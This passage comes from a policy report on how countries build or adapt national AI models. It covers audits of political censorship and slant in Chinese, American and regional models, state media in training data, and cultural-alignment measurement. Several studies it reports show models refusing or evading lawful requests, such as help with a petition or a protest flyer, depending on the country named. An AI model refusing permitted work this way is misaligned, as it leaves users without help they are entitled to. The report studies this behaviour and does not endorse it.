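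The same document warns that AI Singapore has not aligned the model for safety, and that developers should do this themselves. AI Singapore offers a separate filter, SEA-Guard, trained to recognise harmful content from a Southeast Asian perspective. AI Singapore thus puts language and cultural knowledge in the weights but leaves much of the safety work to whoever deploys the model. That suits a region of many countries with different laws, but it means a ministry cannot assume that a "national" model already complies with local rules.

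India has moved in the opposite direction from Singapore. In May 2025 the company Sarvam AI released Sarvam-M, a version of the French model Mistral Small trained further on Indian languages, mathematics and code. The government had already chosen Sarvam to build a national model, and critics asked why the company was using a French one. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, that it had trained from scratch with government-subsidised computing power. Adapting a foreign model let Sarvam offer something useful while it built up the means to train its own.

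Several European projects also started from French weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, counts six national projects that relied wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland.

An early failure in Taiwan shows that the nationality of the starting model is only part of the problem. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, released CKIP-Llama-2-7b. When users asked it to name their country's leader and national day, it answered Xi Jinping and 1 October, which are correct for the People's Republic of China. The academy withdrew the model within days and described it as one researcher's tool for studying the Ming and Qing dynasties.

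The developers had started from Meta's Llama 2 and Atom-7B, a version of Llama 2 with further training in Chinese. They then took a mainland Chinese dataset, used software to convert its simplified characters into the traditional ones used in Taiwan, and fine-tuned the model on the result. The conversion left the mainland viewpoint intact, so a question about "our" national day kept its mainland answer, even though the developers had chosen American weights. A project that cannot afford its own pretraining can at least write or check its own fine-tuning examples, and it can test a new model with a few hundred questions about the country before releasing it.

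### A localized ChatGPT in Estonia and the UAE

A localized service gives a country a stronger model than it is likely to build on its own, and the supplier does most of the technical work. The supplier also keeps the weights, so it decides what the government may change.

Under OpenAI's rules of February 2026, only some limits apply to every deployment, including those it develops with governments. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or to manipulate people or discourage them from taking part in civic life. Its promises to change only tone and not facts, and to disclose what it omits for legal reasons, are listed separately, as commitments for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI will also identify any information it adds, which is a useful safeguard if a government would rather insert its own message than delete others.

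The Estonian pilot hardly tests these rules. OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to the local school curriculum and teaching methods, and students learn from different examples than American students would. Russia's government rejects Estonia's official view that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, but most Western historians share it, so a model that presents the evidence fairly will rarely disappoint the Estonian government.

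The United Arab Emirates is a harder case. According to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), OpenAI was working in February 2026 with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, on a version of ChatGPT for the country's government. OpenAI would adapt it through post-training because retraining would cost too much. The model would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. A person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Neither company appears to have announced a finished version.

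Suppose a user asks a chatbot who owns Abu Musa, an island that the UAE claims and where Iran has kept forces since 1971. The chatbot could call the surrounding water the "Arabian Gulf", as Emiratis do, rather than the "Persian Gulf", as Iranians do, which is a political choice of wording. It could also explain that the UAE regards the island as its own and that Iran rejects the claim, which gives the official position without changing the facts. But if it answered only that Abu Musa is an Emirati island under Iranian occupation, the answer would be one-sided, even though it states the UAE's sincere position and invents no events.

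"Tone but not facts" can therefore hold only if the government accepts having its position attributed to it, rather than presented as the neutral answer. The disclosure rule for legal omissions is an exception to the rule on facts, though an honest one. If Emirati law prohibited Iran's side of the argument, the user would know from a notice that something was missing, but the remaining facts would still be unbalanced.

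The version for the UAE government may not fall under either promise, because OpenAI would not be offering it directly to consumers. This seems acceptable for internal use, since an Emirati diplomat drafting a speech needs the Emirati position and knows whose position it is. It becomes risky if a ministry later uses the same version to answer citizens' questions, because only OpenAI's general limits would then clearly apply. OpenAI would have to decide whether a one-sided answer amounts to manipulation, and it has commercial reasons to be lenient, since MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, owns a stake in OpenAI.

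Outsiders could check for slant by asking the global and Emirati versions the same questions, but not if only officials can use the Emirati version. Albergotti reports that the global ChatGPT will remain available in the UAE, with notices where the law restricts an answer. He also expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, partly because people can run small open-weight models on their phones.

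### If the supply of weights dries up

A country that builds on foreign weights depends more on future releases than on the weights it already has, because its downloaded copy keeps working but better models soon overtake it. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If every leading developer stopped releasing weights for a year, that gap would grow to 16 to 19 months for everyone who relied on the old weights.

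Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing's intentions matter most. According to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, Reuters revealed in July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options including a ban on public release. Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source the same month. Leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no pressure to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* questions how long the consensus on openness will last.

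In October the government followed with draft export controls. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an analysis for CNAS, Chilukuri treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open weights and considers what it means for countries that want their own AI. The shift is not certain, because the draft exempts technology that is already public, as AsiaOne reported, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The July advice in Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* still applies: Chinese open models are not about to vanish, but nobody should assume that every future release will be open.

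Companies can also close their models for their own reasons. Alibaba already offers its top-end Qwen Max models only as hosted services. Consensusdrift warns that many national projects will need a new starting model if Meta keeps its most advanced models closed, though Meta has continued to release some smaller ones. A complete halt to open releases is unlikely while Google, Mistral, the Swiss universities and several Chinese companies all publish weights. Developers are more likely to keep releasing modest models and reserve the best for paying customers. Modest models could be enough for translation and public information services, but not for a national project that promised its citizens a world-class assistant.

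Hosted services can disappear much faster. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using some of Anthropic's most advanced models, including Mythos 5, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) confirms that the department had lifted the controls by 9 July. A foreign ministry that relied on those models would have lost them until then, whereas no government can switch off weights already downloaded to another country's machines. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the policy analyst Saif Khan predicts that the episode will push other countries, at least slightly, towards Chinese open weights.

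Free weights can create a subtler dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares releasing them to the telecoms strategy of the Chinese company Huawei, with the supplier giving away the model and then selling the products around it. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* likewise warns Europe that careless adoption of Chinese models would replace one dependence with another. The telecoms comparison overstates the dependence created by the weights alone, since a language model is easier to replace than a national phone network. It is more convincing when a government also buys the supplier's cloud services and builds its software around them.

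The best protection is to own whatever can be reused with a different starting model, above all the local training examples and test questions. AI Singapore can change suppliers easily because it has both. A ministry should also keep its own copy of the weights and licence, and try out a second starting model before it needs one.

### Matching the route to the need

A country can combine the three routes. For example, a government might translate confidential files with a model on its own machines and buy a hosted service for tasks that need the strongest model. The table compares the routes for a country that must prioritize one.

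| | Train from scratch | Adapt foreign open weights | Buy a localized service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Highest, and it recurs with each new generation | Far lower; the Qwen-based SEA-LION took about 1/330 of the computation of Apertus | No large training run, but continuing fees |
| Control over values | Pretraining and post-training, unless foreign data or judges shape the answers | Post-training, on top of someone else's pretraining | Only what the supplier allows |
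| Dependence | Chips, and any borrowed data or judges | Future releases; nobody can withdraw a copy already downloaded | The supplier and its government, either of which can cut off access |
| Quality | Behind the leading models in Switzerland and South Korea | Near that of the best open models, if the country can afford to run a large one | Usually the highest |
| Choose it if | Officials must be able to inspect the training data, and funding will last for years | The priority is local languages or keeping data at home on a modest budget | The priority is quality, and the government accepts that the supplier may refuse its political line |
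| Check first | Who wrote and graded the post-training examples | What the starting model says about the country, and whether a second one would work | Which promises cover the product, and what happens if access stops |

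## Checking what restrictions and slants a starting model already carries

Before a ministry adapts another developer's model, it needs to know what the model refuses, what it gets wrong and whom it favours. It also needs to know whether each behaviour comes from the weights or from filters on the developer's hosted service, which a downloaded copy lacks.

### How to run an audit

Suppose the ministry is considering two starting models, one Chinese and one American. It could audit them like this:

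1. Write requests that differ only in the country. "Help me organise a lawful petition about bus fares in Beijing" gets a twin about Washington and another about an invented city. If the model helps with the other two and declines the one about Beijing, the place made the difference. This is a matched-pair test with an extra control.
2. Add factual questions with an answer key. No two countries share a history, so facts rarely come in pairs. Staff decide beforehand which points a correct answer must contain.
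3. Translate everything into the developer's main language and the languages that citizens will use.
4. Ask each question several times, in a new conversation each time.
5. Score refusals, evasions, factual errors and favourable or hostile treatment separately.
6. Put the same questions to the developer's hosted service and to the same weights on the ministry's own machines.

Repeated runs matter because a model's answers vary. Ablove and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen service five times, in Chinese, why Qin Gang lost his job as China's foreign minister. Four answers cited his official dismissal and reports of an extramarital affair. The other claimed that nobody had dismissed him and that officials rotate routinely. If a model gives such an answer 20 percent of the time, the chance of missing it is 80 percent with one run, 33 percent (0.8⁵) with five, and about 1 percent with 20. Repeating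 questions doesn't replace asking a variety of them, though, since 2,000 answers can still cover only 20 questions.

Forty requests, three places, three languages and ten runs make 3,600 answers per model, and twice that if the hosted service is included. Software therefore has to do most of the scoring, while people check a sample. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had two AI reviewers score each answer and compared the results with human judgements on 480 of them. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

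Defining a refusal needs more care than the software does. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) counted short answers as refusals if they contained stock phrases of refusal. The Oversight Board, which asked models for satirical poems about governments, also counted a poem as a refusal if it only praised its target. Both definitions are reasonable, but such differences make it unsafe to compare refusal rates across studies.

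A model's own explanation is poor evidence of why it refused. In the Oversight Board's tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes saying that it made no such material about any political leader. But it made all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III.

### Why Chinese models refuse more questions about China

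Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. All but two of the models dated from 2023. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

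The models rank differently on factual errors. BaiChuan gave a completely inaccurate answer about 8 percent of the time, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent, while DeepSeek did so about 22 percent of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons work. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Errors like these may do more harm than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, while someone who has never heard of Liu has no reason to doubt the answer.

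Censorship aside, the gap could arise because Chinese developers have weaker technology, more cautious models or customers with different tastes. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, about topics that China's government lets people discuss or publicises itself. They confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each topic. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. General weakness or caution should have affected these answers too, so neither can account for the whole difference.

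That test doesn't rule out another explanation, which is that the training data has gaps. Chinese censors delete sensitive material from websites that developers use for pretraining, so a model might know little about those topics. But English-language text on them is plentiful, so the gaps should mostly affect questions in Chinese. Although all the models refused more often in Chinese, the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Deliberate restriction is therefore more likely to be the main cause, though training data probably contributes.

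The study cannot show that China's regulations caused the restriction. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, which fits a legal explanation. But its academic origins could also explain why it refused less, and one model is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Comparisons between small groups of models depend heavily on which models are included. Liu and colleagues tested four American and four Chinese models on harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, and on non-political requests of similar severity. The Chinese models' refusal rate exceeded the American models' by 18.4 percentage points more on the political requests than on the non-political ones. But 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would produce a difference at least that large. When the researchers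 removed GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared.

Their matched requests avoid this problem because each model is compared with itself. The researchers wrote 216 political requests on 18 topics, all lawful and non-violent, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The table shows the share of requests that the models refused in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
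|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

For example, Kimi gave a practical plan when a user wanted help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city. It declined the same request when the cities were Chinese, and pointed the user to official channels. General caution cannot explain a 62-point gap between requests that differ only in location. The invented places are a weaker control because two of the names, Kingsport and Fairhaven, also belong to real American towns, but this doesn't affect the comparison between China and a foreign democracy.

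The experiment shows that the word "Beijing" changes the answer, but not who caused this or at what stage of training. Chinese law alone doesn't easily explain it, because the American models also refused far more often when a request concerned China, and their developers don't answer to Chinese censors for these products. Those models may have learned from training text that Chinese politics is a risky topic, or from safety training that a user in China could get hurt.

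### Organising people and criticising the government

The same experiment separated requests to express an opinion from requests to organise other people, and requests that supported the government from those that opposed it. The Chinese models refused as follows, averaged over all three settings:

| | Express an opinion | Organise others |
|---|---|---|
| In support of the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
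| Against the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused requests to organise lawful support for the government more often than requests to write criticism of it. Liu and colleagues connect this with earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people onto the streets. Organising raised refusals by 27 points for political activities but by 8 points for comparable non-political ones, so a more innocent explanation, that models treat any request to gather a crowd as risky, can account for only part of the effect.

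The models' restrictions still reach further than that research would predict. They refused about 42 percent of requests that merely criticised a government. When the researchers asked for a classification instead of help, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95 percent of these critical requests as non-mobilising, so they could distinguish criticism from organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers restrict too much because regulators punish them when their models refuse too little. The extra refusals could also be a side effect of ordinary safety training, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

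Encyclopedia-style questions are therefore not enough for the ministry's tests. A citizen is at least as likely to want help with a petition, a complaint or a leaflet as to want an account of 1989, and a model that passes a history test could still refuse to help with any of those documents.

### Results that change with the language

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It asked questions in four languages and calculated the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the answers agreed with. The share was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. An English-only audit would have missed most of the problem. Moonshot has since released newer models, including the Kimi K2.6 used in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

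CAISI has a stake in what it finds, because the administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence". In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. The announcement quoted the commerce secretary as concluding that "American AI dominates". CAISI's stake does not make its measurements wrong, but the Kimi result is more persuasive than the DeepSeek one, because a tester trying to discredit Chinese models would be unlikely to report that one of them was relatively uncensored in English. The scores from the two evaluations are not comparable, because CAISI expanded its question set between them.

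Whether the Chinese-language score matters depends on who will use the model. A Chilean ministry with a Spanish-language chatbot might reasonably accept it. Singapore cannot, because Mandarin is one of its official languages, and neither can a foreign ministry that wants the model to summarise Chinese documents.

Models are not always stricter in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in explicit refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign democracy shrank by 42 points, to about 20. This was partly because the models more often evaded a request than declined it outright. They sent the user to official channels or hedged so heavily that the answer was of little use. Such evasions made up 23 percent of the Chinese answers to political requests, compared with 2 percent of the English ones. Counting evasions as failures to help widened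 the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English. The scoring of the Chinese answers is still preliminary.

One study found that models agree with the party's positions less in English than in Chinese, while the other found that they give China more special treatment in English when asked for help. An auditor who tested in only one language and counted only refusals would get a misleading picture, whichever language they chose.

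### Separating the filter from the weights

The ministry cannot use the results above to predict how a downloaded copy will behave unless it also knows whether the model's weights or the host's filter produced them. Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs, where either can produce the same refusal. Liu and colleagues counted a block by the platform as a refusal by the model.

Ablove and colleagues observed the filters directly by comparing what each company's server sent with what the user saw on screen. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, with five runs of each. They intercepted and decrypted the traffic between their browser and the servers. When they asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a connection error and a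 warning about inappropriate content. A tester who read only the screen would have wrongly recorded that Qwen refused to name China's leader.

Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. Filters on the question were very consistent. Four of the services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese. Filters on the answer were erratic because they depended on what the model happened to write. Only 29 of the 349 questions they caught had the same outcome in all five runs. Smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found no sign that the services filtered differently by location.

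The models also refused some questions themselves. In 1,200 attempts, Ablove and colleagues noted 36 stock refusals that DeepSeek's model had written and 230 blocks by its filters. These counts don't show how restrictive the weights are relative to the filters, because a question that the filter stops never reaches the model, which might have refused it too.

Running the weights without the service fills that gap. The ministry can then compare the two results question by question:

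| Developer's service | Same weights, run locally | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers | A filter or hidden instruction, which the downloaded copy lacks |
| Refuses | Refuses | The weights, though the service may have a filter as well |
| Answers | Refuses | The two copies probably differ in version, settings or instructions |

The comparison is only fair if both copies are the same version and neither searches the web. DeepSeek's service answered 22 percent of the sensitive questions when it completed a web search and 88 percent when it skipped the search. It may have tended to search on the more delicate questions, but a tester who left search on for only one copy would not know what had caused the difference between the two.

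Testing an open-weight model through a third-party cloud company is a partial substitute for testing a local copy. The Oversight Board tested two DeepSeek models through Google's cloud, with Google's optional filters turned off. The models refused 30 and 35 percent of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments that restrict speech. The requests never passed through DeepSeek's service, so its filters could not have caused the refusals. The most likely source is the weights, and a ministry that downloaded these models should expect the same behaviour.

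When a developer publishes both the pretrained model and the finished assistant, comparing them can sometimes show which stage of training introduced a restriction or gap. If the pretrained model continues a paragraph about 1989 with accurate detail but the assistant declines to discuss it, post-training is the likely cause. If neither can give an accurate account of what happened, the gap comes from the pretraining documents.

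### How state media gets into models that the state does not control

Training documents can also add a slant that no developer intended. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues combine six studies to argue that governments already influence foreign models through the text they put online.

CulturaX is an open collection of web text for training models. Researchers compared its Chinese-language documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with this material. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from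 3 to 24 percent, depending on the subject.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The rest had spread to other parts of the internet. A developer who tried to remove state media by blocking official sites would therefore leave most of it in place.

OpenAI and its competitors do not publish their training data, so in the second study the researchers looked for indirect evidence that it included state media. They gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that the state media text was in their training data.

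The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an American model with little Chinese in its training data, and further pretrained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and random web pages. When asked about China's government in Chinese, the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

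This is the only one of the six studies that changes the training text and observes the result, so it provides the best evidence of cause. The comparison with unscripted news shows that the scripts have an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. But the 80 percent figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. A small, old model with limited Chinese may also be easier to influence than one already trained on billions of Chinese pages.

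The next two studies returned to commercial models and compared their answers in Chinese and English. According to Waight and colleagues' companion website, nine people who did not know which answer was which rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China in 75 percent of comparisons. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked. This difference could arise without state influence if people who write in Chinese simply view China more favourably than people who write in English.

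The last study therefore looked beyond China, at 37 countries each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. When Messing, a co-author, repeated the analysis with 2026 models and 38 countries, he found a very strong correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. But countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much their people write online and what they dare to write. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence best explains all six. Their case is convincing for China, where they traced the text itself, and more tentative elsewhere.

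The problem persists in newer models. Messing found that they completed state-media phrases much more often than the older ones did, and that every one he tested was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine models in both languages, and in English it used party phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Asking in Chinese cannot explain those English answers, so DeepSeek's choices of data or post-training may have added to the effect.

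A ministry cannot avoid the influence of foreign state media by choosing American weights. A national project that collects more text in its own language could also accidentally give its model its own government's slant, particularly if the country's press is not free.

### Models from every region lean somewhere

American models can be restrictive as well as slanted. In March 2026 the Oversight Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey punish such criticism, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States permit it or seldom enforce their laws against it. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the first group and 14 percent about the second, but the models differed widely. All the requests were in English and came from Australia.

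| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The developer's country predicts little here. An American model has the widest gap in the table, and the two DeepSeek models look much like Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Llama. The company isn't a reliable predictor either, since Google's two models behaved quite differently.

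Local speech law cannot be the whole explanation either, because Taiwan protects political criticism, yet models refused unusually many requests about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan and 7.5 percent of those about the other four permissive places. The models may be responding to a learned association between certain subjects and sensitivity, possibly from training text or safety training examples. The Oversight Board considers both sources possible, along with deliberate restrictions.

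The gap between restrictive and permissive places also depended on the task. When the Oversight Board asked for yes-or-no opinions on the same leaders and institutions, the models refused 41 percent of the time for both groups. The opinions they did give favoured some governments much more than others. The Board counted an answer as favourable if it approved of the government's performance, recommended supporting it or saw no good reason to protest. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered favourably about China all 60 times. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 percent of its answers about China and 2 percent of those about Turkey. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was favourable in 56 percent of its answers about Taiwan and in none about Turkey or Saudi Arabia. These are small samples, and advice against protesting may reflect concern for the user's safety more than support for the government. When models advised against protest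 in restrictive countries, their reasoning mentioned risk 57 percent of the time.

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) looked for slant less directly. In late 2024 they asked 19 models from China, Russia, the Arab world, Israel, Europe and the United States to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in up to six languages. They then had each model rate, in a new conversation, how positive its own description was on a five-point scale. Models give unstable answers to opinion questionnaires, and asking for a description avoids this problem because it resembles an ordinary question. However, because each model rates its own descriptions, one that rates praise for the people it favours as neutral would understate its slant.

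The descriptions differed by region in mostly predictable ways. Relative to Chinese models answering in Chinese, American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists most favourably. The Chinese models gave relatively favourable descriptions of Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Western models as a group favoured people associated with equality, minority rights and multiculturalism, while models from Arab countries described them less favourably.

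Models from the same country differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures than the other American models, and xAI's Grok was more favourable to champions of national sovereignty. Alibaba's Qwen leaned more towards the United States and Europe than Baidu's model did, which Buyl and colleagues attribute to Alibaba's international ambitions. A ministry can therefore infer little about a model's slant from its country of origin and should test the particular version it plans to use.

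Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, and they compared the models only with each other because they doubt that a neutral position exists. They are right that nobody can point to a model with no outlook to use as a baseline, but that applies to tone and emphasis more than to facts. A ministry can reject the answer that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist without a target standard, but it needs one to decide whether a model describes Edward Snowden too warmly.

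## Adapting a model to a country and measuring the result

Once the ministry has audited and chosen a starting model, it may want the model to answer more like the country's people. It then needs to measure how far the model's answers are from the public's before and after changing the model. Most researchers measure this with the World Values Survey, so their scores reflect public opinion rather than the law or the government's position.

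### From a survey question to a score

One of the survey's questions is "How important is God in your life?", which people answer on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). Researchers turn it into a test like this:

1. They work out what share of the country's respondents chose each answer, leaving out people who refused or didn't know.
2. They put the same question and options to the model.
3. They work out the model's shares. They can ask many times and count the answers, read off the probability that the model gives each option, or ask it to estimate the percentages itself.
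4. They calculate the distance between the two sets of shares, and average it over all the questions.

The choice in step 3 affects the result. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes earlier research in which models came closest to public opinion when they estimated percentages. Models that could describe a group's opinions accurately often failed to reproduce them when they gave individual answers.

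A common score for step 4 is similarity, defined as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. Call the country's share for an answer *p*, the model's share *q*, and the average of the two *m*. The distance, summed over all the answers, is

√(½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)).

The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the country and the model have no answer in common. Suppose a country answers a three-option question 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the model answers it 90, 10 and 0 percent. The averages are 70, 20 and 10 percent. The sum comparing the country with these averages is 0.133, and the sum for the model is 0.226. Their mean is 0.180, and its square root gives a distance of 0.42. The similarity is 1 minus the distance, or 0.58. The model's most frequent answer matches the country's, but the model greatly overstates how many people choose it and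 never gives the answer that one person in five would choose.

A similarity of 0.58 means little without something to compare it with. In this example, a program that picked among the three answers at random would score 0.84, because the country's opinions are fairly evenly spread. One that always gave the majority answer would score 0.44. A test therefore needs simple baselines like these, and it should also compare the model's answers with opinions in other countries. If training makes the model resemble the neighbouring countries just as much, it has not adapted the model to this country in particular.

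The Jensen-Shannon distance also ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a country answers 1 to the question about God, a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 10 both get the worst possible distance, 1. Czolgowski and Iyasele therefore prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. Divided by its maximum, this distance is 0.11 for the first model and 1 for the second. The Wasserstein distance is therefore better for scales, while Jensen-Shannon suits questions whose options have no natural order.

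Both distances measure distributional pluralism, so they yield no usable score for a chatbot that sets out the main views on a question instead of picking an option.

### Naming the country in the prompt

The easiest way to adapt a model to a country is to name the country in the prompt. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico. In one version, they asked only the question, in the local language. The other versions added "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan" or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

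The table shows how much closer each version brought the model to the public's views than the plain question in English did. A negative number means the model moved further away.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
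| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The models started at distances of about 0.31 to 0.37, and even the best results reduced the distance by only about a fifth. Some distance was unavoidable because each model gave one answer per question, and a single answer cannot match a public that disagrees. Asking in the local language, with no other change, achieved almost nothing and moved three of the four models slightly further from the people who speak it.

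The models adapted best when asked what Jordanians would say, which is a question a researcher might ask. A Jordanian citizen is more likely to mention where she lives and ask for advice, and in that case the models barely adapted. It isn't obvious that they should, because a woman in Amman who asks whether to go back to work may not want the national majority's opinion of working mothers. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on this, but a ministry would have to decide which behavior it wants.

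The gains were largest for countries that differ most from the models' usual answers, including Jordan, Egypt, India and China. They were smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's predictions moved away from public opinion. Religion was the easiest subject to predict, while trust in institutions and questions about democracy were much harder. GPT-5.4 failed to predict that Chinese respondents report unusually high trust in institutions. It also overestimated how much trust Indians report and how optimistic Argentines and Colombians are about science. One would expect this pattern from a model that relies mainly on countries' reputations. A ministry that cares about attitudes to courts or elections would need its own data.

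Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three regional models: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None predicted its home public as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini did. Jais's predictions for the three Arab countries moved 0.022 away from the survey, while GPT-5.4's moved 0.114 closer. A ministry therefore cannot assume that a local model predicts local opinion better than a foreign one. The comparison does not rule out a benefit from local training, because Jais and YandexGPT have only 8 billion parameters each, against 235 billion for the Qwen model.

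### Steering the model's activations

A ministry that holds the weights can also intervene inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. Activation steering changes those numbers while the model is running and leaves the weights alone. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, applied it to three small open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google:

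1. They assembled 600 dilemmas, each with two options that reflect opposite values. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days off that employees choose, and the model has to support or oppose the change.
2. For half of the dilemmas, they recorded the activations once with each option attached, and subtracted one set from the other. The average difference, *v*, is a direction that separates, for example, secular choices from traditional ones.
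3. On the other half, they added a multiple of that direction to the activations *h* at four layers, so that *h*′ = *h* + α*v*. A positive α pushes the model towards one value and a negative α towards the other.
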